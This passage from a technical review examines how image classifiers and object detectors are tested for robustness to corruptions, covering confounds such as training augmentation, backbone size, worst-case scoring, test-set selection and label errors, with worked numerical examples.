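The figures of Liu and colleagues show why such an estimate needs care. With robustness scored as 100 minus the mCE, so that higher is better, a straight line fitted to their 13 CNNs trained normally on ImageNet rises by 3.3 points for each extra point of clean accuracy. The 11 transformers trained in the same way lie 3.4 points above this line on average, which looks like a modest advantage for transformers.

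That average combines very different networks. The three ViTs lie 9 to 12 points above the line, and the two Swins lie 5 points below it. The other six, from the XCiT and T2T families, lie 1 to 5 points above it. Without the ViTs, the average advantage falls to 0.7 points. Individual CNNs lie up to 5 points from the line, so an advantage that small isn't strong evidence that the architecture is responsible.

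The ViTs also gain unusually little accuracy from their size. ViT-L has 290 million parameters but only 75.2% clean accuracy, barely more than ViT-S with 21 million. A good training recipe can do far better with this kind of network: DeiT-B reached 81.8% in the tests by Bai and colleagues. The regression therefore compares large, poorly trained ViTs with small ResNets of the same accuracy. It has no term for the quality of the recipe, so what appears to be an effect of architecture may be an effect of size or training.

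Adding more checkpoints won't separate the effects of architecture and training recipe if the two always change together. Nearly all public ConvNeXt checkpoints come from modern recipes and many ResNets from older ones, so a regression can't estimate how a ConvNeXt would do with an old recipe. The 11 transformers also belong to four families, and checkpoints from the same family resemble each other, so treating all 11 as independent makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

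Liu and colleagues attribute ConvNeXt's robustness to patches, larger kernels and fewer activation and normalisation layers, citing experiments by Wang and colleagues. The patches are a doubtful explanation because ConvNeXt's are 4 by 4, a size that gave no consistent benefit in those experiments. The other two differences and the training recipe are more plausible explanations, but comparing finished checkpoints can't separate their effects.

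Rahman and Lee (2023) describe their test of 58 models in *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model* as having a unified training setup, but they retrained only a few of the networks and used existing weights for the rest, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. Their table gives ConvNeXt a clean accuracy of 87.8%, yet its scores on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are all within a point of those that Liu and colleagues report for a ConvNeXt-B with 83.8% clean accuracy. The clean score may belong to a different checkpoint, in which case the table overstates how much accuracy ConvNeXt loses on those three datasets.

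Surveying public checkpoints and retraining models are most useful together. A survey can show that Swin and ViT behave differently, which a study of one transformer would miss. Retraining can then test whether a feature such as patch size causes the difference.

### Training on something close to the test

Augmentation that resembles the test corruptions can raise a robustness score without making a network more robust in general. Bai and colleagues found a clear example using an attack that covers up to 10% of an image with four textured patches, chosen to make the network fail. Under this attack, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which also covers part of each image, using a patch from another image. The next table compares how augmentation affects robustness to the patch attack and to the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

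| Network and augmentation | Accuracy under patch attack (%) | Average error on ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none of the three | 19.7 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-50, RandAugment and Mixup | 31.7 | 52.3 |
| ResNet-50, RandAugment and CutMix | 52.4 | 56.3 |
| DeiT-S, all three | 47.7 | 48.0 |

RandAugment with CutMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy under the patch attack by almost 33 points, putting it ahead of DeiT-S, but lowered its error on ImageNet-C by only 0.6 points. RandAugment with Mixup helped much less against patches but lowered the ImageNet-C error much more. The first ResNet-50 used a different learning-rate schedule in the two tests, which changed its ImageNet-C error by about a point. A tester who used only the patch attack and didn't know about CutMix would have mistaken a difference in training for a large difference between architectures.

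The same problem can be harder to see in an average over 15 corruptions. Suppose an augmentation resembles four of them and lowers a network's error by 16 points on each, but doesn't affect the other 11. The average error falls by 16 × 4/15, or 4.3 points, which equals the gap between DeiT-S and the best ResNet-50 in the 100-epoch test. From the average alone, we can't tell whether a network has learned to handle four of the corruptions or is slightly better at all 15.

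Giving both networks the same augmentation doesn't fully remove the problem, since one may benefit more from it. Tang and colleagues found that AugMix, which blends several randomly distorted copies of a photograph, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 41.4% to 44.3%. It raised the accuracy of MLP-Mixer, a patch-based network with neither convolution nor attention, from 26.6% to 40.3%, which narrowed the gap between them from 14.8 points to 4.0. Part of MLP-Mixer's gain may come from better training in general, because networks with few built-in assumptions about images tend to overfit without strong augmentation.

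Testers can check whether a network's advantage comes from its training by listing the distortions in each training recipe and reporting separate averages for corruptions that resemble them and corruptions that don't, much as *NoisyMix* does for noise. If the advantage disappears on the dissimilar corruptions, the network's training is a more likely cause than its architecture. The check is harder for checkpoints pre-trained on large web collections, which can contain real fog, blur and heavy compression that nobody has listed.

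### Newer architectures

These controlled comparisons date from 2021 to 2023, so they don't cover state-space models such as Vision Mamba, which appeared in 2024. A state-space model replaces self-attention with layers that process the patches in sequence and update a running summary. Its patch size, normalisation and training recipe can match a ViT's, so researchers could replace only the self-attention layers of a ViT, tune both versions equally, and test whether the new layers themselves change the response to corruption.

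## How do object detectors respond, and does the backbone's robustness carry over?

Image corruptions reduce the mAP of standard detectors by roughly a third to two thirds. A better backbone limits this drop more reliably than a better detector head. But the backbone most robust as a classifier may not give the most robust detector, because developers usually retrain the backbone when they attach it to a detector head.

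### Ways a detector can fail

If fog hides a small, distant ball in a photograph of a large dog, a classifier can still correctly return "dog", but a detector that finds only the dog has missed half of the objects, even if its box is perfect.

| Failure | Example | Effect on mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | no box around the ball | lowers recall |
| False box | a patch of noise labelled "bird" | lowers precision |
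| Wrong label | a box around the dog labelled "cat" | adds a miss for one class and a false box for the other |
| Poor localisation | a box much wider than the dog | makes the box wrong at strict overlap thresholds |
| Lower confidence | a correct box drops from 0.9 to 0.4 | lowers mAP only if false boxes now rank higher |

Michaelis and colleagues illustrate two of these failures with Faster R-CNN, which labelled a dragon as a bird in one picture and missed the dragon in a snowy one. In an example from *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of segmentation models and detectors, blur and simulated fog made a transformer-based detector misplace its boxes and miss most objects. An adversarial attack made the same detector draw boxes where there were no objects.

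Lower confidence can cause failures that mAP doesn't measure, because mAP uses confidence only to rank the boxes. Suppose a detector finds both dogs in a test set with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and draws one false box at 0.3. The correct boxes rank first, so average precision is 1. If darkening the images halves all three confidences, the ranking and average precision stay the same, but a program that ignores boxes below 0.5 now finds no dogs. If blur instead lowers the dogs to 0.6 and 0.25 and leaves the false box at 0.3, the false box ranks above a correct one and average precision falls to about 0.83. Anyone who uses a fixed confidence threshold should therefore also count missed objects and false boxes at that threshold.

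Small objects are especially vulnerable to localisation errors. If a box has the right size but lies d pixels to one side of an object w pixels wide, its intersection over union with the correct box is

(w − d) / (w + d)

A three-pixel error gives an overlap of 0.96 for a dog 160 pixels wide but only 0.68 for a ball 16 pixels wide. The dog's box counts as correct at all ten of COCO's overlap thresholds, but the ball's counts at only four. Blur a few pixels wide can also erase most of the ball's detail while leaving the dog easy to recognise.

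### Backbone and head under corruption

On COCO, Michaelis and colleagues first changed the backbone of one detector, then kept the backbone and changed the head. Their baseline was Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50. Mask R-CNN extends this design to also predict object outlines, and Cascade R-CNN refines each box in several stages. The backbones included ResNeXt, a ResNet whose layers process channels in parallel groups, and networks with deformable convolutions, which adjust the positions a filter reads to suit the image.

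| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | Corrupted mAP | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2 |
| **Different head** | | | | |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 50.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 37.3 | 18.7 | 50.1 |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 49.7 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 50.2 |
| **Different backbone** | | | | |
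| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 54.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50, deformable | 40.0 | 22.4 | 56.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 | 41.3 | 23.4 | 56.6 |

The better backbones improved mAP about as much on corrupted images as on clean ones, while the better heads improved it only about half as much on corrupted images. ResNeXt-101 added 5.0 points on clean images and 5.2 on corrupted ones. Cascade Mask R-CNN added 4.9 points on clean images and 2.5 on corrupted ones. The last row of each group therefore has almost the same clean mAP, but the detector with the better backbone scores 2.7 points higher on corrupted images.

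The case for improving the backbone holds under both retention and absolute drop. Retention is about 50% for every head and rises with better backbones. The absolute drop is about 18 points for every backbone and grows to more than 20 with the cascade heads. Only retention, however, makes the better backbones look more robust than the baseline. Michaelis and colleagues found that the penalty stayed constant across backbones for every corruption except blur.

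They suggest that a better head can't recover information that the backbone has already lost. Their results fit this explanation: deformable convolutions in the backbone raised corrupted mAP by nearly the same amount with either head, 4.2 points in Faster R-CNN and 4.6 in Mask R-CNN. But all of these backbones are CNNs, so the table can't show whether a transformer would do better.

Hybrid Task Cascade scored highest, with 50.6 mAP on clean images, 32.7 on corrupted ones and a retention of 64.7%. It combined a ResNeXt-101 with a more elaborate head and extra training data, so its lead can't be attributed to any one of them.

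Retention also varied greatly between datasets. Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 kept 60.4% of its score on Pascal, 50.2% on COCO and 33.4% on Cityscapes. Pascal's score is more lenient about box positions, but COCO and Cityscapes use the same kind of average, and their clean scores were almost identical (36.3 and 36.4). Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes has many small objects, which is a plausible cause, though the datasets also differ in scenes, categories and image sizes. Whatever the cause, retention on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to performance on street scenes.

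### DetecBench's 61 detectors

DetecBench, the detection part of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, covers far more designs, with 61 detectors and 4,087 evaluations. Most of the detectors are public checkpoints, and nearly all are trained on COCO. The benchmark uses the 15 familiar corruptions and a newer set of "3D" corruptions, which use the estimated distance of each part of the scene so that, for example, simulated fog can thicken with distance and camera motion can blur near objects more than far ones.

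The paper reports that detectors with transformer backbones "clearly outperform" those with CNN backbones under corruption, although ConvNeXt-B, a modern CNN, comes close to the transformers. Parameter count correlates only moderately with robustness. Heads based on learned queries, as in DETR, score highest on clean images, but under corruption they beat other heads only with a large Swin backbone. This last result agrees with Michaelis and colleagues' finding that the backbone matters more than the head.

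These conclusions rest on an unusual score from DetecBench, the lowest mAP that a detector has under any single corruption at severity 3. The paper's introduction mentions 25 corruptions, but the score uses 23 (15 standard and eight 3D). DetecBench leaves out two kinds of video compression because testing them on two of the detectors would have taken too much computation.

The minimum mAP across corruptions depends only on the hardest one. Suppose one detector scores 30 mAP on 22 corruptions and 2 on the last, and another scores 20 on the same 22 and 3 on the last. The second has the higher minimum, although the first is far better on the other 22 corruptions. The minimum is useful to someone who expects the hardest condition and needs to know whether the detector will still work, but it is a poor way to compare backbones in general.

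A worst-case score is even less informative if every detector fails the hardest test. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports that detectors did reasonably well on most corruptions but failed almost completely on a few 3D ones (fog and two kinds of motion blur). All of them therefore have very low worst-case scores, which is a floor effect. A small gap between two scores near zero can't show how the detectors compare under ordinary noise or blur.

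DetecBench also doesn't divide the worst-case score by clean mAP. It finds a strong correlation between the two, which we would expect even if corruption lowered every detector's mAP by the same proportion. A transformer's higher worst-case score could therefore come from its higher clean mAP.

The paper states that its findings also hold for average scores. For detectors, its appendix plots average mAP under the 3D corruptions against average mAP under the standard ones and finds a strong correlation. This is useful to testers because the 3D corruptions take a lot of computation and seem to rank detectors in much the same order as the standard ones. But both averages still depend on clean performance. If three detectors have clean scores of 30, 40 and 50, and each keeps 60% of its score under standard corruptions and 50% under 3D ones, the two averages correlate perfectly even though the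 detectors are equally robust when measured by retention.

DetecBench's list of COCO models contains 43 detectors with a ResNet or ResNeXt backbone, 6 with ConvNeXt and 11 with Swin, so its comparison of CNNs with transformers mostly compares older CNNs with Swin. Only one detector on the list, RTMDet, uses ConvNeXt-B, so there is little evidence for the claim that ConvNeXt-B comes close to the transformers.

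Five of the 11 Swin detectors use Swin-L, which has almost eight times as many parameters as ResNet-50. Three detector designs, Co-DETR, DDQ-DETR and DINO (unrelated to the DINOv2 backbone), appear with both backbones. The paper describes their performance under corruption as very poor with ResNet-50, but they are among the best with Swin-L. Because the detector design stays the same, the head can't be the main cause of this difference. But Swin-L differs from ResNet-50 in both size and architecture, so the comparison can't separate those two effects. The modest correlation with parameter count can't separate them either, because the largest backbones in the collection are all Swins.

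The same data allow a better comparison. Five detectors (Cascade R-CNN, Deformable DETR, PAA, Sparse R-CNN and TOOD) appear with both ConvNeXt-S and Swin-S, which are almost equal in size. In the classifier tests by Liu and colleagues, these two backbones had the same clean accuracy, but ConvNeXt-S was more robust to corruption. To test directly whether that advantage carries over, one could divide each detector's average corrupted mAP by its clean mAP and take the difference within each of the five pairs. This needs no new training, because the project has released its individual results.

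The newest detector on the list, MM Grounding DINO, dates from January 2024, so the results don't cover the latest YOLO versions or RF-DETR, a transformer-based detector released in 2025. MM Grounding DINO and GLIP are open-vocabulary detectors, which look for objects described in text rather than objects from a fixed list of categories. MM Grounding DINO was among the most robust models in the benchmark, but both detectors use the large Swin-L backbone, so their results can't separate the effect of learning from text and the effect of the backbone.

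### Does robustness survive fine-tuning?

In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) tested whether a classifier's robustness carries over to a detector. They attached a Mask R-CNN head to four backbones pre-trained on ImageNet: an ordinary ResNet-50, two ResNet-50s trained to resist corruption, and a Swin-T with no special robustness training. One of the robust ResNets used ANT, which adds noise chosen to be difficult for the network. The other combined AugMix with DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through altered neural networks.

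The backbones were first frozen so that training changed only the heads. The table shows the percentage of clean mAP that each detector lost on COCO.

| Frozen backbone | Noise | Blur | Digital | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.1 | 44.0 | 21.2 | 17.6 |
| ResNet-50, ANT | 21.9 | 39.3 | 17.7 | 16.2 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 16.4 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 11.3 |
| Swin-T | 18.0 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 10.1 |

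Robustness carried over from classification to detection when the backbone stayed fixed. The pattern of losses also reflects the backbone's original training. ANT reduced the loss under noise by 14 points but the loss under weather by just over one point. Weighting each group by its number of corruptions gives average losses of about 29% for the ordinary ResNet-50, 24% with ANT, 18% with DeepAugment and AugMix, and 21% for Swin-T. Michaelis and colleagues found losses of 50%, but they averaged over all five severities and Yamada and Otani did not, so the figures are not comparable.

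Developers rarely freeze the backbone, since detectors generally score higher when the whole network is trained. After full fine-tuning, the robust ResNets still lost less than the ordinary one, but Swin-T now lost the least. The ResNet with DeepAugment and AugMix had been the most robust of the four as a classifier, so choosing a backbone by its ImageNet-C result would not have produced the most robust detector.

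Yamada and Otani attribute the change to the source of the robustness. Fine-tuning overwrites the weights, which data augmentation affects, but leaves the architecture unchanged. Their results fit this explanation, but they trained the detectors with different settings. Swin-T used the settings from the original Swin paper, while the ResNets used MMDetection's defaults with a learning rate chosen from three values. The better training settings may have helped Swin-T, and the frozen comparison has the same weakness. The study also didn't test ConvNeXt, so it can't show whether the advantage is specific to transformers or shared by newer designs in general.

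Another experiment provides stronger evidence that a backbone's robustness as a classifier can be a misleading guide to its robustness in a detector. Yamada and Otani fine-tuned four ResNet-50s that had been adversarially trained at different strengths. The one with the weakest adversarial training was the most robust of the four on ImageNet-C, yet it lost the largest share of its mAP on corrupted COCO images. Part of this reversal may come from the measure, because comparing the share of mAP lost tends to favour weak models, and the other three had lower clean mAP.

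A larger backbone isn't always more robust after fine-tuning either. With pre-training on the 1,000-category ImageNet, Swin-B lost more of its mAP under corruption than the smaller Swin-S. Yamada and Otani suspect that the larger network needed more pre-training data. In their segmentation test, a Swin-B pre-trained on the full ImageNet did lose less than Swin-S.

**Augmentation during detector training.** Developers can augment the images used to train the detector instead of relying on a robust backbone. Michaelis and colleagues tried both approaches with stylised images, which replace a photograph's textures with those of a painting. Using stylised images in ImageNet pre-training raised a detector's corrupted mAP on COCO by at most 0.7 points. Adding stylised copies of the COCO images to the detector's training data raised it by 2.2 points, from 18.2 to 20.4, though clean mAP fell from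 36.3 to 34.6. The two tests used slightly different versions of Faster R-CNN, but the difference in gains is large. On Cityscapes, the second approach raised corrupted mAP from 12.2 to 17.2 and lowered clean mAP by only 0.1 points.

Such augmentation can improve retention while making the detector worse. When Michaelis and colleagues replaced all the COCO training images with stylised ones, retention rose from 50.2% to 65.6%, but corrupted mAP fell from 18.2 to 14.1. Yamada and Otani found the same problem with PRIME, a method that applies random distortions during training. They started from a ResNet-50 that had already been pre-trained with PRIME:

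| Fine-tuning on COCO | Clean mAP | Corrupted mAP | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without PRIME | 36.4 | 28.3 | 22.3 |
| With PRIME | 31.5 | 24.8 | 21.2 |

PRIME reduced the relative loss by one percentage point but also lowered corrupted mAP by 3.5 points. Yamada and Otani had kept the settings designed for ImageNet classification, so better tuning might avoid this drop. On COCO, lower learning rates similarly preserved more of the backbone's robustness in relative terms, but the detector scored lower on both clean and corrupted images.

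### Backbones under a common detector

Goldblum and colleagues attached every backbone to the same detector, Cascade Mask R-CNN, to reduce the influence of the head, and tried the same number of training settings for each. ConvNeXt-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21K performed best on clean COCO images, followed by SwinV2-B, a later version of Swin, and then ConvNeXt-B pre-trained on the 1,000-category ImageNet. A modern CNN therefore leads when the detector is the same, at least among backbones up to ConvNeXt-B's size.

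To test detectors on changed images, they trained them to find cars in about 10,000 street scenes from a video game and tested them on real photographs from Cityscapes. The three best backbones were all ConvNeXts: ConvNeXt-B with ordinary ImageNet pre-training came first, the smaller ConvNeXt-T second, and ConvNeXt-B with ImageNet-21K pre-training third. More pre-training data didn't help. These results are evidence against a general advantage for transformers in detection, but the test didn't cover corruption, and a detector that copes with the move from game graphics to photographs may still be sensitive to noise or blur.

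Goldblum and colleagues found that transformers gained much more than CNNs from training the whole network instead of only the head. Their finding concerns performance on clean images, but it means that freezing the backbone puts transformers at a disadvantage. Swin-T's rise to first place after full fine-tuning may therefore reflect both how well transformers adapt to detection and how much robustness they retain.

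A backbone that performs well on clean images in one task usually does so in others. Goldblum and colleagues typically found rank correlations above 0.8 between pairs of tasks. The ranking can still change among similar models. Of their three smallest backbones, EfficientNet-B0 was the best for classification and ResNet-18 the worst, but ResNet-18 was the best for detection. Since clean rankings can reverse, a backbone's classification results can't replace a test of the finished detector.

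**Input size** is harder to separate from the other influences because none of these experiments varied it alone. Detectors resize each photograph before processing it. The COCO models of Michaelis and colleagues scale the shorter side to 800 pixels, so a 16-pixel ball in a photograph 480 pixels high grows to about 27 pixels. The ball stays at 16 pixels in a detector that takes the photograph at its original size. The models that enlarge the photograph may find more small objects simply because their feature maps cover each object with more positions.

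A tester can also accidentally make one detector's task easier by corrupting photographs after resizing them. If we apply a three-pixel-wide blur to the original photograph and then enlarge it to a height of 800 pixels, the blur grows to five pixels and the ball to 27, so the blur still covers 19% of the ball's width. If we enlarge the photograph first and then apply the three-pixel blur, it covers only 11%. To give all detectors the same picture, we should corrupt the original photographs and let each detector resize them afterwards. We could then measure the effect of input size itself by testing one design at two input sizes, with separate training for each.

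### Correct boxes after rotation, shifts and rescaling

Rotating the old box and drawing an upright one around it gives a round object too large a label, and the error matters even at small angles. A square box with sides of length a becomes a box with sides of

a (cos θ + sin θ)

for a rotation by θ between 0 and 90 degrees. Its area grows by a factor of

(cos θ + sin θ)² = 1 + sin 2θ

A perfect detection lies entirely inside this enlarged box, so its intersection over union with the label is 1 / (1 + sin 2θ).

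| Rotation | Area of the label, relative to the correct box | Overlap of a perfect detection | COCO thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 1.07 | 0.935 | 9 of 10 |
| 5° | 1.17 | 0.852 | 8 of 10 |
| 10° | 1.34 | 0.745 | 5 of 10 |
| 20° | 1.64 | 0.609 | 3 of 10 |
| 30° | 1.87 | 0.536 | 1 of 10 |

When an image of a round object is rotated by ten degrees, a perfect detection falls just below the 0.75 overlap threshold. If every object in the test set were round, this rotation would reduce a perfect detector's mAP from 100% to 50%, the same relative loss that real corruptions caused in the ResNet-50 detectors. Long objects can be affected even more. For an ellipse that starts 200 pixels wide and 50 high, the correct box after a ten-degree rotation is about 197 by 60 pixels, but the label is 206 by 84, so their overlap is only 0.69.

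Using the same wrong labels for every detector doesn't make the comparison fair, because the labels reward boxes that are too large. Consider a detector whose boxes around round objects are always 15% too wide and 15% too high:

| Overlap with the label after a 10° rotation | Correct label | Enlarged label |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | 1.00 | 0.745 |
| Detector with oversized boxes | 0.756 | 0.985 |

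The worse detector ranks first when scored against the enlarged labels. A detector trained with rotation augmentation that used the same faulty labels could learn to draw oversized boxes and gain an advantage in this test. Yamada and Otani avoided a related problem in training by removing PRIME's geometric distortions, which would have misaligned the images and their boxes.

COCO's object outlines avoid this problem if testers cut off any part that leaves the image before they draw the new box. If a dataset has boxes but no outlines, rotations by 90, 180 or 270 degrees still give exact labels, because the sides of the box stay horizontal and vertical. But we can't infer from results for these large rotations how a detector responds to a camera that tilts by five degrees.

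Shifts need no such correction, except for objects that cross the edge of the image. But they can change a detector's output through the aliasing described for classifiers and through the removal of duplicate boxes. Suppose a detector draws two boxes around the same dog, with confidences of 0.81 and 0.80, and keeps only the more confident one. If a one-pixel shift reverses their order, the detector keeps the other box. If the first box overlaps the dog's label by 0.77 and the second by 0.73, the detection changes from correct to incorrect at the 0.75 threshold, even though both boxes barely moved relative to the dog. Manfredi and Wang suspected that duplicate removal caused CenterNet's sensitivity to one-pixel shifts.

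Rescaling also gives exact boxes, but it can distort scores for small objects. COCO counts an object as small if its area is below 32 by 32 pixels. Halving a photograph's width and height shrinks an object of 50 by 50 pixels to 25 by 25, which moves it into this group. The small-object scores before and after rescaling then cover different sets of objects, and the score can rise just because easier objects have joined the group. Testers can avoid this by grouping objects by their size in the original photograph and keeping those groups after rescaling.

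## Which test images make a comparison fair, and do its results extend to natural variation?

The choice of test images can reverse the ranking of two models even if the transformation and the measure stay the same. A ranking based on artificially blurred or fogged photographs also may not hold for photographs of real fog.

### All images, or only those that every model first gets right

Keeping only the images that every model first gets right removes the influence of clean accuracy, but it can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that two invented models, E and F, classify 1,000 photographs before and after blurring:

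| Result on the clean photographs | Number | E right after blur | F right after blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 650 | 520 | 546 |
| Only E right | 150 | 60 | 10 |
| Only F right | 50 | 10 | 15 |
| Neither right | 150 | 10 | 9 |
| **All photographs** | 1,000 | 600 | 580 |

E leads by 60% to 58% on all the photographs, but F leads by 84% to 80% on the 650 that both models classify correctly before blurring. E's lead on the full set comes from photographs that F couldn't classify even without blur. The whole table is more useful than either total, because E is the better choice for a user who wants correct labels, while F is less sensitive to blur on those 650 photographs.

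The 650 photographs are easier than average, and the selection depends on which models take part. Suppose we add a weak third model that is right on only 400 of the 650, mostly the easiest ones. After blurring, E might be right on 380 of these 400 and F on 372. E now leads on the common set, although neither model's answers have changed. Testers can avoid this by using a fixed panel of other models to choose the easy images, so that adding a model to the comparison doesn't change the test images.

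Testing only images the network first classified correctly also makes harmless changes look harmful. Accuracy on these images starts at 100%, so it can only fall. The small shift that lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.2 points on all the photographs would lower it by about five points on those it first got right, because the images that the shift would turn from wrong to right are no longer there to offset the losses. A tester can correct for this by selecting images using one clean crop and measuring clean accuracy on a slightly different one.

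Selecting images that a model gets wrong causes a larger distortion. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs score close to chance on this set. Among more accurate networks, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy comes with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. Another ResNet-50 would probably misclassify many of the same photographs, so ImageNet-A is a poor set for comparing ResNet-50 with a transformer. This weakens the ImageNet-A result that Bai and colleagues reported for their hybrid network.

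Selection is less obvious in COCO-DC, a set of 1,127 COCO validation images that *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2024) uses to test detectors against changed backgrounds. Using only images whose objects stand out clearly makes the backgrounds easier to replace, but it leaves out the cluttered scenes in which objects are hardest to separate.

### Reused, memorised and mislabelled photographs

Developers have compared networks on the same 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs for more than a decade. Anyone who picks the best of several checkpoints on the test images will tend to pick a lucky one. The standard error of an 80% accuracy on 50,000 photographs is

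√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50,000) = 0.18 percentage points

If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will score about 0.3 points too high on average. With 1,000 photographs, the excess is about 2.4 points. Real checkpoints make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the bias. Corrupting the photographs doesn't fully remove the bias, because the corrupted copies show the same scenes. The simple remedy is to choose checkpoints on one set of photographs and compare them on another.

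ImageNet-V2 can be used to check the effects of this reuse. Networks are less accurate on it than on the original ImageNet set, although people do about equally well on both. But Taori and colleagues found that a network's accuracy on the original set predicts its accuracy on the new one almost perfectly. If reuse had mainly benefited the newest and most heavily tuned networks, those networks would fall below this trend. Reuse has therefore probably changed the ranking of ordinary ImageNet networks very little.

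The evidence for detectors is less clear. *COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on 6,782 images from the web, including paintings, tattoos and photographs of bad weather. Longer training raised mAP on COCO but didn't improve robustness on the new images. The paper suggests that the detectors may have overfitted to the COCO test images, but they could also have improved on ordinary photographs in general without improving on images such as tattoos. Testing them on a second set of ordinary photographs, like ImageNet-V2, would separate the two explanations.

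**Overlap with pre-training data** is hard to rule out for models trained on web images. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs, and Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, point out that many such models come with little information about their training data. If 5% of the test photographs were in the training set, and this raises the model's accuracy on them by 20 points, its overall clean accuracy is one point too high. The overlap could make the drop in accuracy under blur look smaller or larger, because a model that has memorised a photograph may still recognise it when blurred, or may recognise only a nearly exact copy and lose the advantage.

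OpenCLIP's training data is public, so testers can search it for near-duplicates of the test images and report results that leave out any images with matches. For models with secret training data, the safest test photographs are ones taken after the developers collected the data.

**Label errors** do less harm than we might expect if they are random. Let e be the share of wrong labels, and assume that no model happens to give the wrong label on those images. A true accuracy of a then appears as (1 − e)a, so

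measured drop = (1 − e) × true drop
measured retention = true retention

If 5% of labels are wrong and this multiplies every accuracy by 0.95, a 20-point drop appears as 19 points, and retention doesn't change because the factor cancels. Real errors can be systematic, and if the training labels contain the same mistakes, a network can raise its score by learning them. Label errors also rarely explain a large drop alone. Taori and colleagues mention that Ali Borji found possible label errors in ObjectNet, a set of images of everyday objects in varied scenes, but that accuracy still dropped substantially after he accounted for them.

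A test can also count correct answers as mistakes when a photograph shows several objects but has only one label. For example, if a picture of a dog and a ball is labeled only "ball" and blur hides the ball, a classifier that switches to "dog" is marked wrong. Testers can accept the name of any object in the picture, or leave such pictures out and limit their conclusions to photographs of single objects.

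### Class balance, centred objects and crowding

If most test images belong to one class, overall accuracy can hide a failure on a rare class. Suppose a test set has 900 cars and 100 trams, and fog lowers accuracy from 95% to 94% on cars and from 80% to 40% on trams. Overall accuracy falls by only 4.9 points, from 93.5% to 88.6%. Koddenbrock and colleagues instead use balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies. In this example, it falls by 20.5 points, from 87.5% to 67%. Balanced accuracy suits their street-scene data, where the number of images per class ranges from 156 to 4,660.

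ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, but keeping only the images that all models classify correctly usually leaves the classes unequal in size. An easy class might keep 48 photographs and a difficult one only ten. Averaging by class restores equal weight, though the result for the difficult class depends on very few photographs.

Mao and colleagues note that web searches for a single object mostly return pictures with that object large and in the centre. Shifts and crops are unusually harmless to such pictures. In a 224-pixel image, a centred dog 112 pixels wide has 56 pixels of free space on each side, so shifting the image by a quarter of its width would not cut off any of the dog. If the dog were only 20 pixels from one edge, the same shift towards that edge would cut off about a third of it. Centred objects may partly explain why Maheshwari's classifiers lost only four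 or five points under 25% shifts. A tester with object outlines can report results separately for central and off-centre objects.

For detectors, the number and size of the objects also matter. COCO-O has 26,624 boxes, or 3.9 per image, compared with about seven in the COCO validation set. Its paintings average 5.1 boxes and its tattoos 1.6, so a difference in mAP between them reflects crowding as well as style. Mao and colleagues checked a narrower point, whether COCO-O's larger share of single-object images affects performance, and found the effect negligible.

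Crowding can affect detector designs differently. Suppose two people stand so close that their correct boxes overlap by 0.6. A detector whose non-maximum suppression has an overlap limit of 0.5 can't report both people, even in a clear photograph, but a detector without this step can. If blur makes the boxes less precise, more pairs of neighbours may cross the limit. A test would miss this difference if it used only pictures of single objects, and exaggerate it if it used only crowds. Testers should use the mix of scenes they expect in practice and also report separate results for small objects and crowded scenes.

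### Where in the pipeline to apply the transformation

Corrupting the original photographs before each model resizes them suits both classifiers and detectors, because fog, blur and sensor noise also occur before resizing in real use. But the same corruption setting then affects photographs of different sizes differently. If resizing averages neighbouring pixels, noise that is independent from pixel to pixel falls in proportion to the image's width. Shrinking a photograph to 224 pixels wide reduces noise of strength σ to 0.45σ if the photograph was 500 pixels wide, and to 0.11σ if it was 2,000 pixels wide.

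Testers can avoid this by first resizing every photograph to a common size, larger than the input of any model in the comparison. They then apply the transformation once, save the result without further compression, and let each model resize and crop it in its usual way. A model that takes larger inputs can still use the extra detail. One-pixel shifts are an exception and belong after each model's resizing, because a one-pixel shift in a 1,000-pixel-wide photograph becomes less than a quarter of a pixel when the photograph is shrunk to 224 pixels wide.

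Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute the ImageNet-C images at 224 by 224 pixels. A network with a 384-pixel input has to enlarge them, but its clean score is measured on the original photographs in full detail. Part of its measured drop in accuracy therefore comes from the lower resolution. For a fair clean score, we should reduce the clean photographs to 224 by 224 pixels too.

**Borders.** Since the way we fill empty corners affects accuracy, it is better to avoid filling altogether by cutting the test image from the middle of a larger photograph. To fill a square crop of width c after a rotation by θ, the photograph has to be at least

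c (cos θ + sin θ)

pixels wide and high. A 224-pixel crop needs 274 pixels for a rotation of 15 degrees and 306 for 30 degrees. The clean version should be the central crop of the same width, so that both versions show the object at the same scale. This works less well for detection, because the crop removes objects near the edges.

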